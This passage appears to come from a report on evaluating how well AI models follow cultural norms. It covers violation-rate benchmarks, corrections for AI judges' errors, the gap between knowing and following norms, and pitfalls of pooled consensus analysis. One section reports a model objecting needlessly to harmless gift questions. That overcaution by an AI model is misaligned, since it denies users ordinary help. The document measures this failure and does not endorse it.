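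The weighted mean is probably the best single figure, because it uses both the importance ratings and the level of conformity. But its weights are less exact than they look. If the four-point scale ran from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, the weighted mean would be 0.78. More seriously, any average lets good conduct on minor norms make up for a grave breach, so an evaluator should report the rate for each norm alongside the mean.

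### The Cultural Compass test

Cheng and colleagues measured how often AI models broke norms in free-form replies, though they did not calculate a consonance score. They took the norms from NormAd, a collection of etiquette from many countries, and created 40 prompts for each norm. In each prompt, a user wants a recommendation, a perspective, an explanation or a piece of writing. Each of these four types of prompt comes in five situations, with and without the name of the country.

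In two of the five situations, the norm applies between people, and the user either challenges it or needs an answer that takes it into account. In two others, the norm applies to the AI model's own manner, and the prompt either encourages the model to break it or requires the model to uphold it. The fifth situation is a control in which the norm is irrelevant.

Each AI model answered each prompt once. An AI judge, meaning a language model that grades outputs, then read the prompt and picked the relevant norms from a list. A second AI judge read the response and decided whether it broke any of them. The violation rates were:

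| AI model | Between people, country not named | Between people, country named | Towards the user, country not named | Towards the user, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

All three AI models are now old. Naming the country reduced Gemini's violations of norms between people but slightly increased Claude's. Cheng and colleagues ran the test only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

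They present these results as a demonstration and leave checking the judges against human experts to future work. Until then, the rates show how often one AI system flagged another's output, which may differ from how often people in those countries would object. Using two judges in sequence also compounds their mistakes. If the first finds 80 per cent of the norms that apply and the second catches 90 per cent of the violations it looks for, together they catch only 72 per cent of violations.

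The AI models had lower violation rates for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The models may have followed the Asian norms less closely, or the judges may have applied those norms more crudely. *Not What, But How* (2026), a large audit of AI responses, similarly warns that its own violation rates reflect both the AI models' behaviour and the cultural assumptions of the measure.

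### Outputs that neither keep nor break a norm

Newer AI models have far lower violation rates in *CultureForest* (2026), a test with 5,378 scenarios from 53 countries and regions. A small language model judges the answers using the labels satisfy, neutral and violate. Nearly every AI model violated a norm less than 1 per cent of the time in open-ended answers.

On norms that people should never break, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied the norm in 70.2 per cent of cases, violated it in 0.4 per cent, and was neutral, neither satisfying nor violating it, in 29.4 per cent. An evaluator who subtracts the violation rate from 1 would score the model at 0.996, while one who counts only satisfied norms would score it at 0.702.

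Whether an omission counts as conforming depends on the norm. A condolence message that does not offer help breaks a norm that calls for such an offer, while one that does not mention deadlines follows the norm against mentioning them. The evaluator should decide how to score omissions for each norm before seeing any outputs.

*CultureForest* instead penalises every neutral answer half as much as a violation. It also gives half weight to norms that people may sometimes break, which makes it the nearest published equivalent of Dressler's weighted scale. However, three AI models, rather than a community, determined the weights by judging whether breaking each norm was ever acceptable. The choice of penalty and weight hardly affects comparisons, since the ranking of the evaluated models stayed the same under all 25 combinations that the researchers tried. It would still affect the absolute score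 that a consonance measure reports.

The drop from *Cultural Compass* to *CultureForest* may partly reflect differences in the prompts as well as progress. Many *CultureForest* questions ask directly how to behave appropriately in a named country, such as how a young Afghan man should greet a female cousin. In *Cultural Compass*, some users had already broken the norm or were arguing against it, and the AI model had to resist agreeing with them.

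### Choosing prompts and leaving out irrelevant norms

The mix of prompts acts as a second, hidden set of weights. Suppose that an AI model breaks norms in 30 per cent of replies to users who challenge them and in 5 per cent of other replies. If half the prompts contain a challenge, its violation rate is 17.5 per cent, and if a tenth do, it is 7.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues gave each situation equal space, which is sensible for finding weaknesses. To estimate the violation rate that users encounter, an evaluator should copy the mix of requests in real use, or at least report each type of request separately. Real requests also contain claims about culture, from users and retrieved documents, which *The Culture Within* notes may be outdated, stereotyped or wrong.

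Small changes of format also affect the results. In *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 labelled 70 per cent of universal norms, such as the ban on torture, as belonging to a particular culture when it had to choose between two labels. When the researchers asked about one country at a time, no AI model made that mistake for more than 2 per cent of the universal norms.

The setting can have an even larger effect. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) scored AI models for risky behaviours on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 for political bias when the scenarios named no country, and 1.2 when they were set in Egypt. Part of this gap is probably because changing the country also changed the political disputes in the scenarios. Evaluators should therefore use many different prompts for each norm, because even twenty replies to one prompt reveal little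 about how well a model follows the norm in general.

Control prompts, to which a norm does not apply, can distort the score if the evaluator counts every reply to them as conforming. If a fifth of the prompts are controls, a true violation rate of 0.25 then appears as 0.20. The evaluator should therefore leave controls out of the denominator. They are still worth running because an AI model might raise its score by applying a norm everywhere, for example by adding a religious blessing to every condolence message. The evaluator can report such cases as a separate error.

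*ScopeBench* treats it as an error to impose a norm on people outside the community that holds it. When a statement presented a local norm as binding on everyone, AI models accepted the statement or added errors of their own in 1.8 to 17.1 per cent of cases. When a statement attributed the norm to a neighbouring country, the range was 41.2 to 70.9 per cent. The second result is less reliable, because neighbouring countries often share norms. Liang and colleagues describe the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but Japanese people follow it too, so an AI model that agreed it was a Japanese norm would be right.

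### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An AI judge misses some violations and flags some outputs that conform. If the evaluator knows how often each happens, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the violation rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (share of violations caught − false-flag rate)

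Suppose a judge flags 15 per cent of outputs as violations. If it catches 90 per cent of actual violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of conforming outputs, the true violation rate is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.12. Among 1,000 outputs, about 118 would be violations, and the judge would catch 106 of them. It would also flag 44 of the 882 conforming outputs, so about 29 per cent of its 150 flags would be false.

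With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above one third. If the judges in *Cultural Compass* had the same error rates, Gemini's highest figure would fall from 0.23 to 0.21. Claude's lowest figure, 0.04, would become slightly negative, because the judge's false flags alone should have produced a higher rate. A negative result suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong for those outputs or that the sample is too small.

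Tests of real AI judges suggest that 90 per cent is optimistic. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from four countries marked cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written by AI models. One story set in Bangladesh, for example, put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. No AI judge caught more than 48 per cent of the marked errors. Pinpointing the faulty passage is harder than deciding whether a whole message breaks a given norm, so this figure should not be used directly in the formula. In *CuBEs*, where judges only had to choose one of three labels for a short exchange, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same label as the majority of local annotators 67.7 per cent of the time. There were only five annotators per country, so the majority label is itself uncertain.

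*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction unstable. If a judge catches half of all violations and wrongly flags 30 per cent of conforming outputs, the correction's denominator is only 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined AI judges of customer transactions, concludes that a near-zero rate from an insensitive judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate. This matters for the very low violation rates in *CultureForest*. Its judge agreed with human labels on 81 to 86 per cent of answers from AI models it had not trained on, but violations are so rare that it could miss most of them and still agree this often.

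To measure a judge's error rates, community members have to label some outputs themselves. Suppose they label 100 violations and 100 conforming outputs, and the judge in the earlier example then grades 1,000 more. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.16 for the true violation rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, so it would be better to label about four conforming outputs for every violation.

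If the same people had labelled 200 random outputs and the evaluator had ignored the AI judge, the interval would have been slightly narrower, at about 0.07 to 0.16. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited outputs to grade. For a single AI model in a single community, asking people directly may well be the better choice.

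An AI judge is more attractive if the evaluator can reuse one set of human labels for many AI models. The formula allows this even when the models' violation rates differ, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of their outputs, which is a strong assumption. In *CultureForest*, GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels on 80.6 per cent of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 61.2 per cent of those from a very small Qwen model. Some of this gap could come from a different mix of good and bad answers, but it is large enough that an evaluator should check a few labels for every new AI model.

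Reusing labels from another community is even riskier. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with those of representatives from five African communities. For four of the judges, the correlation with the representatives' scores was 0.67 to 0.80 on Hausa stories but only 0.26 to 0.33 on AmaXhosa stories. The AmaXhosa representatives also agreed less with one another, which makes their average harder to predict.

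Such differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose an AI model breaks norms 12 per cent of the time in two communities, and the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of conforming outputs in both. If the judge catches 90 per cent of violations in one community and 50 per cent in the other, the observed violation rates will be about 15 and 10 per cent. The AI model will seem to behave better in the community where the judge misses more violations.

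## Separating knowledge of norms from conduct

Scoring outputs takes a lot of work because a person or an AI judge has to assess each one. Most tests of AI models' cultural abilities avoid this work by asking questions with fixed answers, such as whether a certain gift is acceptable in a certain country. A correct answer describes what a community expects, so it is evidence of competence, but consonance depends on what the AI model does when nobody asks about the norm.

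### Knowing and doing in Ribeirão Preto

Dressler and colleagues re-interviewed 64 residents about five domains and measured each resident's competence and consonance. If knowing a norm led people to follow it, residents with higher competence should also have had higher consonance. The two scores were significantly correlated in only one domain, social support, at 0.638.

Even this exception probably comes from a flaw in the measurement. For both scores, residents ranked sources of help for imagined problems, once for the community in general and once for themselves. Neither ranking recorded what they had done. The researchers suspect that people used their knowledge of the norm to imagine their own behaviour, so the consonance scale measured something closer to competence. An evaluator would repeat the mistake by asking an AI model what it would write to a bereaved colleague instead of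 having it write the message.

Statistics partly explain the lack of correlation elsewhere. Where people share a cultural model, most of them know it well, so the small differences between their competence scores may be little more than noise and predict little. The sample was also small. With 64 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. When the researchers combined domains, competence in family life, social support and national identity did correlate with overall consonance, at 0.32. Knowledge of norms therefore seems to predict conduct, but only weakly.

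Dressler and colleagues also tested whether consonance or competence better predicted psychological distress, a combination of depressive symptoms and perceived stress. They merged the five consonance scores into one and the five competence scores into two factors. "Status competence" covered two domains, lifestyle and work/education, and "social competence" covered the other three. After adjusting for age, gender and socioeconomic status, people whose consonance was one standard deviation higher had distress about 0.59 standard deviations lower (standardised coefficient −0.587). The coefficients for status and social competence were only −0.197 and −0.070, and the second was not significant.

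Some of consonance's lead may come from the wording of the questions. One item was "I feel that I have achieved success in my life", and a depressed person may disagree with that whatever their circumstances. Lifestyle offers a cleaner comparison because its questions are about possessions and activities. Consonance still had the larger coefficient there, at −0.290 compared with −0.164 for competence, though the gap was smaller. Only the coefficient for consonance was significant.

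### Which tests measure competence

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) argued in *NormAd* that asking an AI model whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India tests only what the model knows, and that it should also be able to apply this knowledge to a particular situation. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and used GPT-4 Turbo to turn them into 2,633 short stories. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party, and the model has to decide whether this was acceptable. It was not acceptable by the Egyptian norm, which is to leave a little food.

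The AI models received different amounts of help with the stories. The best of them judged fewer than 82 per cent of the stories correctly when given the rule itself, while two graduate students scored 95.6 per cent. The best models scored below 60 per cent when given only the country and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. People still scored above 90 per cent, but on only 12 stories for each of three countries. The models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

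Recognising a norm in a NormAd story is harder than reciting it, but the AI model is still judging someone else's behaviour. The model could correctly fault Michael in the story and still give a visitor the wrong advice. NormAd therefore measures competence, and it mostly measures reading comprehension when the prompt supplies the rule.

The same distinction applies to other kinds of test. The table uses the norm that a condolence message should offer practical help:

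| Task | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the norm | Estimate how important staff would consider an offer of help | Competence |
| Judge described behaviour | Decide whether a message without an offer was acceptable | Competence |
| Choose an option | Pick the better of two messages | Competence |
| Predict its own behaviour | Say what it would write to a bereaved colleague | Mostly competence |
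| Do the task | Write the message | Consonance |
| Give its own opinion | Say whether it thinks colleagues should offer help | Neither |

Even the first four tasks measure competence only if the correct answers come from the community. NormAd, *Cultural Compass*, *CultureForest* and *The Culture Within* all take their norms, directly or indirectly, from the Cultural Atlas website. An error there could affect all four, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

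Free-form answers can also reflect knowledge of norms rather than conduct. When a *CultureForest* question asks openly about appropriate behaviour, the wording reveals that a norm is at stake, so the answer is partly a test of recall. The prompts in *Cultural Compass* come closer to measuring conduct, because the user often wants something other than advice on etiquette.

The test format can also greatly change a competence score. In *CultureForest*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right option out of four 96 per cent of the time. When it had to judge each option separately, it got all four right only 51 per cent of the time. Much of this drop could come from the stricter scoring, since an AI model that judges each option with 84 per cent accuracy would get all four right about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). A gap between a multiple-choice score and a conduct score may therefore reflect the difference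 in format more than a difference between knowledge and behaviour.

### Predicting what people consider appropriate

AI models can be very good at estimating a community's ratings, which is the task that consensus analysis gives to human respondents. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, from August 2025, used a survey in which 555 Americans rated 37 behaviours in 15 places on a scale from 0 to 9. Each of the 555 resulting situations, such as laughing at a job interview, received about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating for each situation were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 98 per cent of the participants.

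One objection to the comparison is that the AI models estimated an average rating, while the participants gave their own. Someone who doesn't mind swearing on a bus might rate it 6 while knowing that most people would say 3. The comparison treats this as a three-point error. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed but argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than a personal preference. That is plausible for shouting in church but less convincing for behaviour on which people knowingly differ from their neighbours.

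*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a follow-up by the same group, largely answers the objection. This time the researchers asked 320 people to estimate the averages, and six AI models clearly outperformed the average person. The test was fairer, though the result is weaker than beating all 555 participants.

The follow-up also supports the earlier warning against using AI models as respondents in consensus analysis. Averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate because people made different mistakes, but averaging helped little with the AI models, which made similar mistakes. In the first study, three of the four AI models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than Americans did. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, while the survey average was 6.43. The researchers suggest that the AI models took "reading" to mean private reading,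 while people thought of hymns and scripture.

Both studies covered only the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared GPT-5 and three newer AI models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, using 150 situations. The AI models estimated the differences between societies at only 43 to 49 per cent of their measured size. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given situation, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

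These results are compatible with the American ones because they concern a different comparison. The American studies tested whether an AI model can identify which situations are more acceptable within one society. The same four AI models also did this well in the 90 societies, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but had trouble identifying in which societies the same behaviour is more acceptable.

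An AI model's answers can correlate closely with the ratings of two societies and still miss every difference between them. Suppose that people in society A rate three situations at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.5, and people in society B rate them at 1.6, 1.1 and −1.9. An AI model that answers 1.8, 0.8 and −1.7 for both societies has a correlation of 0.99 with each set of ratings. Some behaviour is welcome almost everywhere and some almost nowhere, so an AI model can get a high competence score by applying generic good manners, even in a community it knows nothing in particular about.

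Accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, which would give AI models more text to learn from. Prompting in the local language helped somewhat, but none of the four AI models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when prompted in Arabic.

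The survey samples were not representative, and on average about 70 per cent of respondents were students. The imbalance probably matters little here, since the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and telling GPT-5 to predict students' ratings barely improved its accuracy. It is less clear whether the AI models lack knowledge of the norms or the prompts failed to bring it out.

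An evaluator can check whether a competence score reflects local knowledge by asking for the ratings a second time without naming the community. If the answers hardly change, the AI model is probably relying on its defaults. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society's name, three of the four AI models gave estimates closest to those they had given for the United States, and the fourth gave estimates closest to those it had given for Australia. This check is most useful for norms on which the community differs from other places.

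### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge and conduct on the same norms. Its benchmark, CulShield, contains 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is the Chinese taboo against giving a man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. A direct question asks whether one can give a Chinese man such a hat. A trap question hides the taboo in a harmless-looking request, which might ask for help choosing a green hat for a Chinese friend.

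In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but did not respect it in 68 per cent of cases, recognised and respected it in 27 per cent, and did not recognise it in the remaining 5 per cent. Recognising a taboo seems to have made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. It behaved safely with 29 per cent of the taboos it recognised and 27 per cent of those it did not, though the second group was small.

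The 68 per cent figure probably overstates the gap. It implies that GPT-4o-mini recognised 95 per cent of the taboos, yet the model answered only 76.1 per cent of the direct questions correctly. CulShield has more than three direct questions per taboo, and one correct answer may have been enough to count as recognition. The model could also have guessed some answers correctly, since the questions were yes/no. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew about 52 per cent of the answers (2 × 0.761 − 1).

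A rough calculation shows that the gap between knowledge and conduct is real, though its size is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini knew 52.2 per cent of the taboos and failed 71.4 per cent of the trap questions. Even if these failures included every taboo it did not know, it must have both known and broken at least 24 per cent of the taboos (0.522 + 0.714 − 1). The figure could be as high as 52 per cent if it broke every taboo it knew.

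An AI model could avoid every taboo by objecting to everything, so CulShield also tests for over-sensitivity with questions that change a detail to reverse the answer. For example, a green hat is a good gift for a Saudi man. GPT-4o-mini wrongly objected in 20 per cent of such cases. But these are yes/no questions too, so they reveal excessive caution only in what the AI model states about norms. To find it in conduct, an evaluator would need to give the model harmless versions of the traps, such as a request for help choosing a green hat for a Saudi friend, and count the needless warnings.

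He and colleagues then fine-tuned several small AI models (trained them further on selected examples). When they trained Qwen3-8B only on good answers to new trap questions, its violation rate fell from 67.5 to 22.0 per cent, but its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 75.6 to 69.0 per cent. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's conduct without improving its stated knowledge.

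The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to over-sensitivity. Lost knowledge seems at least as likely an explanation, because a cautious AI model should do well on questions like the one about the Chinese man, where the correct answer is "no". They got better results by adding training questions based on the World Values Survey. In English, the share of taboos that Qwen3-8B recognised but failed to respect then fell from 63 to 22 per cent.

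All the AI models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026. Greater capability did not prevent failure, as Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 87 per cent of the English traps, more than the less capable GPT-4o-mini did. Newer AI models may do better, but their very low violation rates in *CultureForest* are not enough to show this, because its questions disguise the norm less than CulShield's traps do.

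CulShield also relies on GPT-4o, which wrote the trap questions, helped select them and judged the answers. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both could still have missed the same offences. Because the questions are designed to make AI models fail, the failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would see a model break a taboo.

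### Knowledge that an AI model does not use

An AI model may break a norm because it does not know the norm, or because it knows the norm but does not apply it. In October 2026, *The Culture Within* investigated this by intervening in the internal processing of the models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B.

The reported gap between how well these AI models chose an answer and how well they wrote one gives little reason to think that they knew norms they failed to apply. The models had only two options to choose from, and correcting for guessing lowers their scores on that task to 51, 67 and 75 per cent. Their free responses matched the documented behaviour in 58, 63 and 75 per cent of cases, so the gap almost disappears. The correction is rough, since a free response can also be right by luck.

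Prompts that stated a false norm provide better evidence. One said, for example, that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when a host there normally sets a gift aside to open later. With such prompts, only 16 to 43 per cent of free responses matched the real norm.

To find out whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers blocked the AI models from drawing on the false statement while composing their answers. In cases the models had answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country, blocking the statement raised the share of answers that followed the real norm from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent for Llama and from 17.6 to 85.7 per cent for Gemma. Blocking helped much less in cases the models had got wrong from the start, where only 14 and 26 per cent of answers then followed the real norm.

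Blocking the statement completely is much like deleting it from the prompt, so the recovery mainly shows that the AI models answer correctly when nobody misleads them. It is more informative to block the statement in only some of the layers through which a model processes text. Blocking it in just four of Llama's 32 layers raised the model's score to 66.0 per cent. The AI models also took in true and false norms at the same layers. The researchers conclude that the AI models do little to check a stated norm against what they know.

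Whether the AI models followed the real norm depended heavily on how authoritative the false claim appeared. They followed the real norm in only 5.0 to 7.5 per cent of cases when the prompt attributed the false one to a guide to local customs, but in 43 to 91 per cent when the user expressed doubt about the claim. Conduct tests should therefore include some prompts with false claims about the community, especially when the AI model being tested retrieves documents.

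Teaching an AI model more norms can make this problem worse. Fine-tuning on questions that named only the country raised Llama's score on such questions from 58.6 to 70.4 per cent, but its score when the prompt contained a false norm fell from 17.3 to 5.7 per cent. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the false-norm score to 85.4 per cent, while the score with a true norm in the prompt fell from 93.3 to 86.9 per cent. The researchers warn that an AI model trained to resist false claims may also dismiss people who accurately describe their own community's customs.

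The three AI models were fairly small, tested only in English and scored by AI judges. Larger models may resist false claims more often, as Qwen, the largest, did in most of the tests.

### Testing both on the same norms

To find out why an AI model breaks norms, an evaluator can test knowledge and conduct separately for each norm in the community's answer key. *CultureForest* offers a good test of knowledge, counting a norm as known only if the AI model calls the norm true and its opposite false. An AI model that guesses passes one time in four, compared with one in two for a single true-or-false question.

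To test conduct, the evaluator gives the AI model several tasks to which the norm applies, without mentioning the norm. As before, each task needs a separate conversation, with any memory feature switched off. The evaluator also adds control tasks and decides beforehand how often the AI model must follow a norm to count as keeping it.

Suppose that two AI models each know 80 of 100 norms and keep 60:

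| | AI model A | AI model B |
|---|---|---|
| Known and kept | 60 | 45 |
| Known but broken | 20 | 35 |
| Unknown but kept | 0 | 15 |
| Unknown and broken | 20 | 5 |

AI models A and B would get identical scores on separate tests of knowledge and conduct, but they need different remedies. Model A follows 75 per cent of the norms it knows and none of the others, so teaching it the missing norms could well help. Model B follows 56 per cent of the norms it knows and 75 per cent of those it does not, perhaps because its default behaviour happens to suit the community. There is little reason to expect more knowledge to improve its conduct.

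The evaluator can then repeat the tasks with the norm stated in the prompt. If the AI model now follows a norm it knew but broke before, a standing reminder may be enough. If it still breaks the norm, the cause may be a conflicting instruction, a habit from training or an inability to do what the norm requires. Reminders also carry a risk, because a model that follows any norm stated in the prompt will also follow a wrong one.

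This design differs from the Brazilian study, which compared competence and consonance across people. An evaluator with a single AI model has only one respondent, so the comparison must be across norms instead. Comparing several AI models would raise the same statistical problem as in Ribeirão Preto. The leading models all score above 90 per cent on *CultureForest*'s multiple-choice questions, and such small differences in knowledge cannot predict much about conduct.

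A very capable AI model may know nearly every norm in the answer key. The evaluator will then have too few unknown norms to estimate how much knowledge improves the model's conduct. But the evaluator hardly needs that estimate, because the model will already know almost every norm it breaks.

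## Why one set of norms fails for a mixed population

The scoring methods described so far compare an AI model with a single answer key. They depend on what Romney and colleagues call common truth, the assumption that one key applies to everyone. The analysis therefore treats all disagreement as error or ignorance.

Scoring everyone against one answer key is fair to a novice who takes a quiz about tennis, but it leaves no room for someone who knows a different answer. Suppose that half of an employer's staff grew up expecting a condolence message to promise prayers, and the other half find such a promise intrusive. Nobody is guessing, since each person could accurately describe what their own family and friends expect. The staff are a *mixed population*, a set of users who hold two or more answer keys for the same domain.

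### Why an AI model's users strain the assumption

People in a town have many chances to learn what their neighbours expect. Residents of Ribeirão Preto work for one another and see how other people live, so someone who misjudges a norm is likely to find out. Dressler's group also knew where the city ended, so it could sample contrasting neighbourhoods and check whether their norms differed.

The users of an AI model may have little in common beyond using it. A nurse in Manila and a student in Oslo can send it similar requests without learning each other's norms. A company decides who belongs to this population, and can change it overnight by opening the service in another country. This may change the pooled answer key even though nobody has changed their mind.

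Users in one country can also disagree about norms. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) describe groups with incompatible views of leadership, where some people expect a leader to be authoritative and decisive and others expect collaboration. They also warn that software that predicts whether a post is acceptable in an online community may overlook differences in members' norms. An AI model that coaches new managers or moderates a forum could face such disagreements among users in a single city.

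Nobody appears to have measured how many answer keys the users of a widely used AI model hold. Some domains probably have more than one, and the number likely varies a lot between domains. People may agree more about how to thank someone for a gift than about how to discuss religion with a grieving colleague.

### Two groups with different answer keys

Suppose consensus analysis is applied to a mixed population of 100 respondents from two groups, using 100 yes/no norms. The groups' answer keys agree on 60 norms and differ on the other 40. Each respondent has a competence of 0.8 in their own group's key.

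By the earlier formula, two members of the same group should give the same answer to 82 per cent of the questions. Correcting for guessing gives an agreement of 0.64, which is the product of their competences.

Members of different groups also match 82 per cent of the time on the 60 shared norms. On the 40 disputed norms, they match only when exactly one of them departs from their own group's key, which happens 18 per cent of the time. Their expected agreement is therefore much lower:

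0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.18 = 0.564

2 × 0.564 − 1 = 0.128

The agreement matrix now contains only two values, 0.64 within groups and 0.128 across them. (The diagonal, where each person meets themselves, also gets 0.64, the square of their competence.) Such a matrix has just two eigenvalues above zero. They add up to 100 × 0.64 = 64, and for groups of n₁ and n₂ people their product is:

n₁ × n₂ × (0.64² − 0.128²)

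If the groups have 60 and 40 members, the two eigenvalues are 40.96 and 23.04. Their ratio is about 1.8, well below the customary threshold of 3, so the researcher correctly rejects a single cultural model.

With groups of 90 and 10 members, the eigenvalues are 57.89 and 6.11, a ratio of 9.5. The researcher would readily accept this as a single cultural model. The ratio is even higher than that for contagious diseases in Guatemala, which Romney and colleagues considered a clear case of shared belief. Every competence score is also positive, so that check doesn't reveal the two groups either.

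The competence scores are badly wrong for the minority. Members of the majority correctly score 0.80, but members of the minority score about 0.18, which implies that they know fewer than one answer in five, even though they know 80 per cent of their own group's answers. The score is low because a member of the minority gives the majority's answer to 90 per cent of the shared norms but only 10 per cent of the disputed ones. That makes 58 per cent overall, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

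Weighting people's answers by competence reduces the minority's influence further. Ten people out of 100 would have a tenth of the votes in a headcount, but after weighting they have only about 2 per cent of the influence on the answer key. The weighting is meant to keep ill-informed people from distorting the key, but it also discounts people who are well informed about something else.

These figures are expected values. In real data, sampling noise would blur them and could hide a small group completely. When 41 students took the general knowledge quiz, which had only one set of correct answers, the first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the next four were 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. If a tenth of those students had held a different answer key like the one in the example, they would have added an eigenvalue of little more than 1, which a researcher would have had no reason to notice among the others.

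### What the eigenvalue ratio lets through

If two groups' answer keys agree on 60 of 100 norms, the 3:1 rule misses any minority smaller than about 27 per cent of users. A quarter of users could hold opposite views on 40 norms, and the analysis would still show one shared cultural model.

The rule does worse when the two keys have more in common. The table gives the expected eigenvalue ratio for different degrees of overlap and different group sizes:

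| Norms on which the keys agree | 50 and 50 people | 60 and 40 | 75 and 25 | 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 70 of 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 11.1 |
| 80 of 100 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 90 of 100 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 28.8 |

For two equal groups, the ratio is the number of norms on which the keys agree divided by the number on which they differ. If the keys agree on more than 75 norms, the ratio is above 3 whatever the sizes of the groups. A population split evenly over 20 norms passes with a ratio of 4.0.

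This is a serious weakness for evaluating AI models, because different communities share many norms of ordinary politeness. Two keys for condolence messages might easily agree on four-fifths of the norms, and the remaining fifth could include everything that people feel strongly about.

Interviewing more people does not solve the problem. With 1,000 respondents instead of 100, both eigenvalues would be ten times as large and their ratio would stay the same. Respondents who know their norms better would not help either, because higher competence also raises both eigenvalues in proportion.

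The choice of questions changes the ratio, so an evaluator could create an apparent consensus without meaning to. Suppose two equal groups agree on 60 of 100 norms, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The evaluator then adds 100 norms that nobody disputes, such as not insulting the dead person. The groups now agree on 160 of 200 norms, and the ratio rises to 4.0, even though they still disagree about the same 40. An evaluator should run the analysis again without the items on which nearly everyone agrees, although using fewer questions will make the result noisier.

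### What the pooled score then means

In the 90/10 example, the pooled answer key is the same as the majority's, so the pooled score measures conformity to the majority. An AI model that follows the pooled key perfectly scores 100 per cent, but it follows 60 of the 100 norms in the minority's own key.

Scoring against a pooled key can rank the worse AI model first. Suppose AI model A follows the majority's key for everyone, while AI model B correctly identifies each user's group and follows that group's key. If a tenth of the test messages are for members of the minority, model A scores 100 per cent on the pooled key. Model B scores 96 per cent, because the evaluator marks it wrong on 40 per cent of the norms in those messages. A developer who trained AI models to raise the pooled score would teach them to stop adapting to each user's group.

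When the groups are closer in size, the eigenvalue ratio may show that there is no consensus, but the software will still produce an answer key if the evaluator requests one. For groups of 60 and 40, this is again the majority's key, apart from chance errors. For two equal groups, chance determines the key's answers on the disputed norms, and a second round of interviews could reverse many of them.

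Pooling ratings creates a different problem, because the average can describe a norm that nobody holds. If half the staff rate a promise of prayers at 3 and the other half at 0, the pooled importance is 1.5, which looks like a norm of middling importance. An AI model that promised prayers in a random half of its messages would seem to fit this average rather well, but it would send about half of the recipients the kind of message they did not want.

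When a population is evenly divided over a norm, a model that moves closer to one group's answer key moves further from the other's, so a consonance score has no defined target. The evaluator should not report a pooled score in this case, even with a warning about its uncertainty, because that would imply that more data could bring the estimate closer to a single true value, when there isn't one.

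### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

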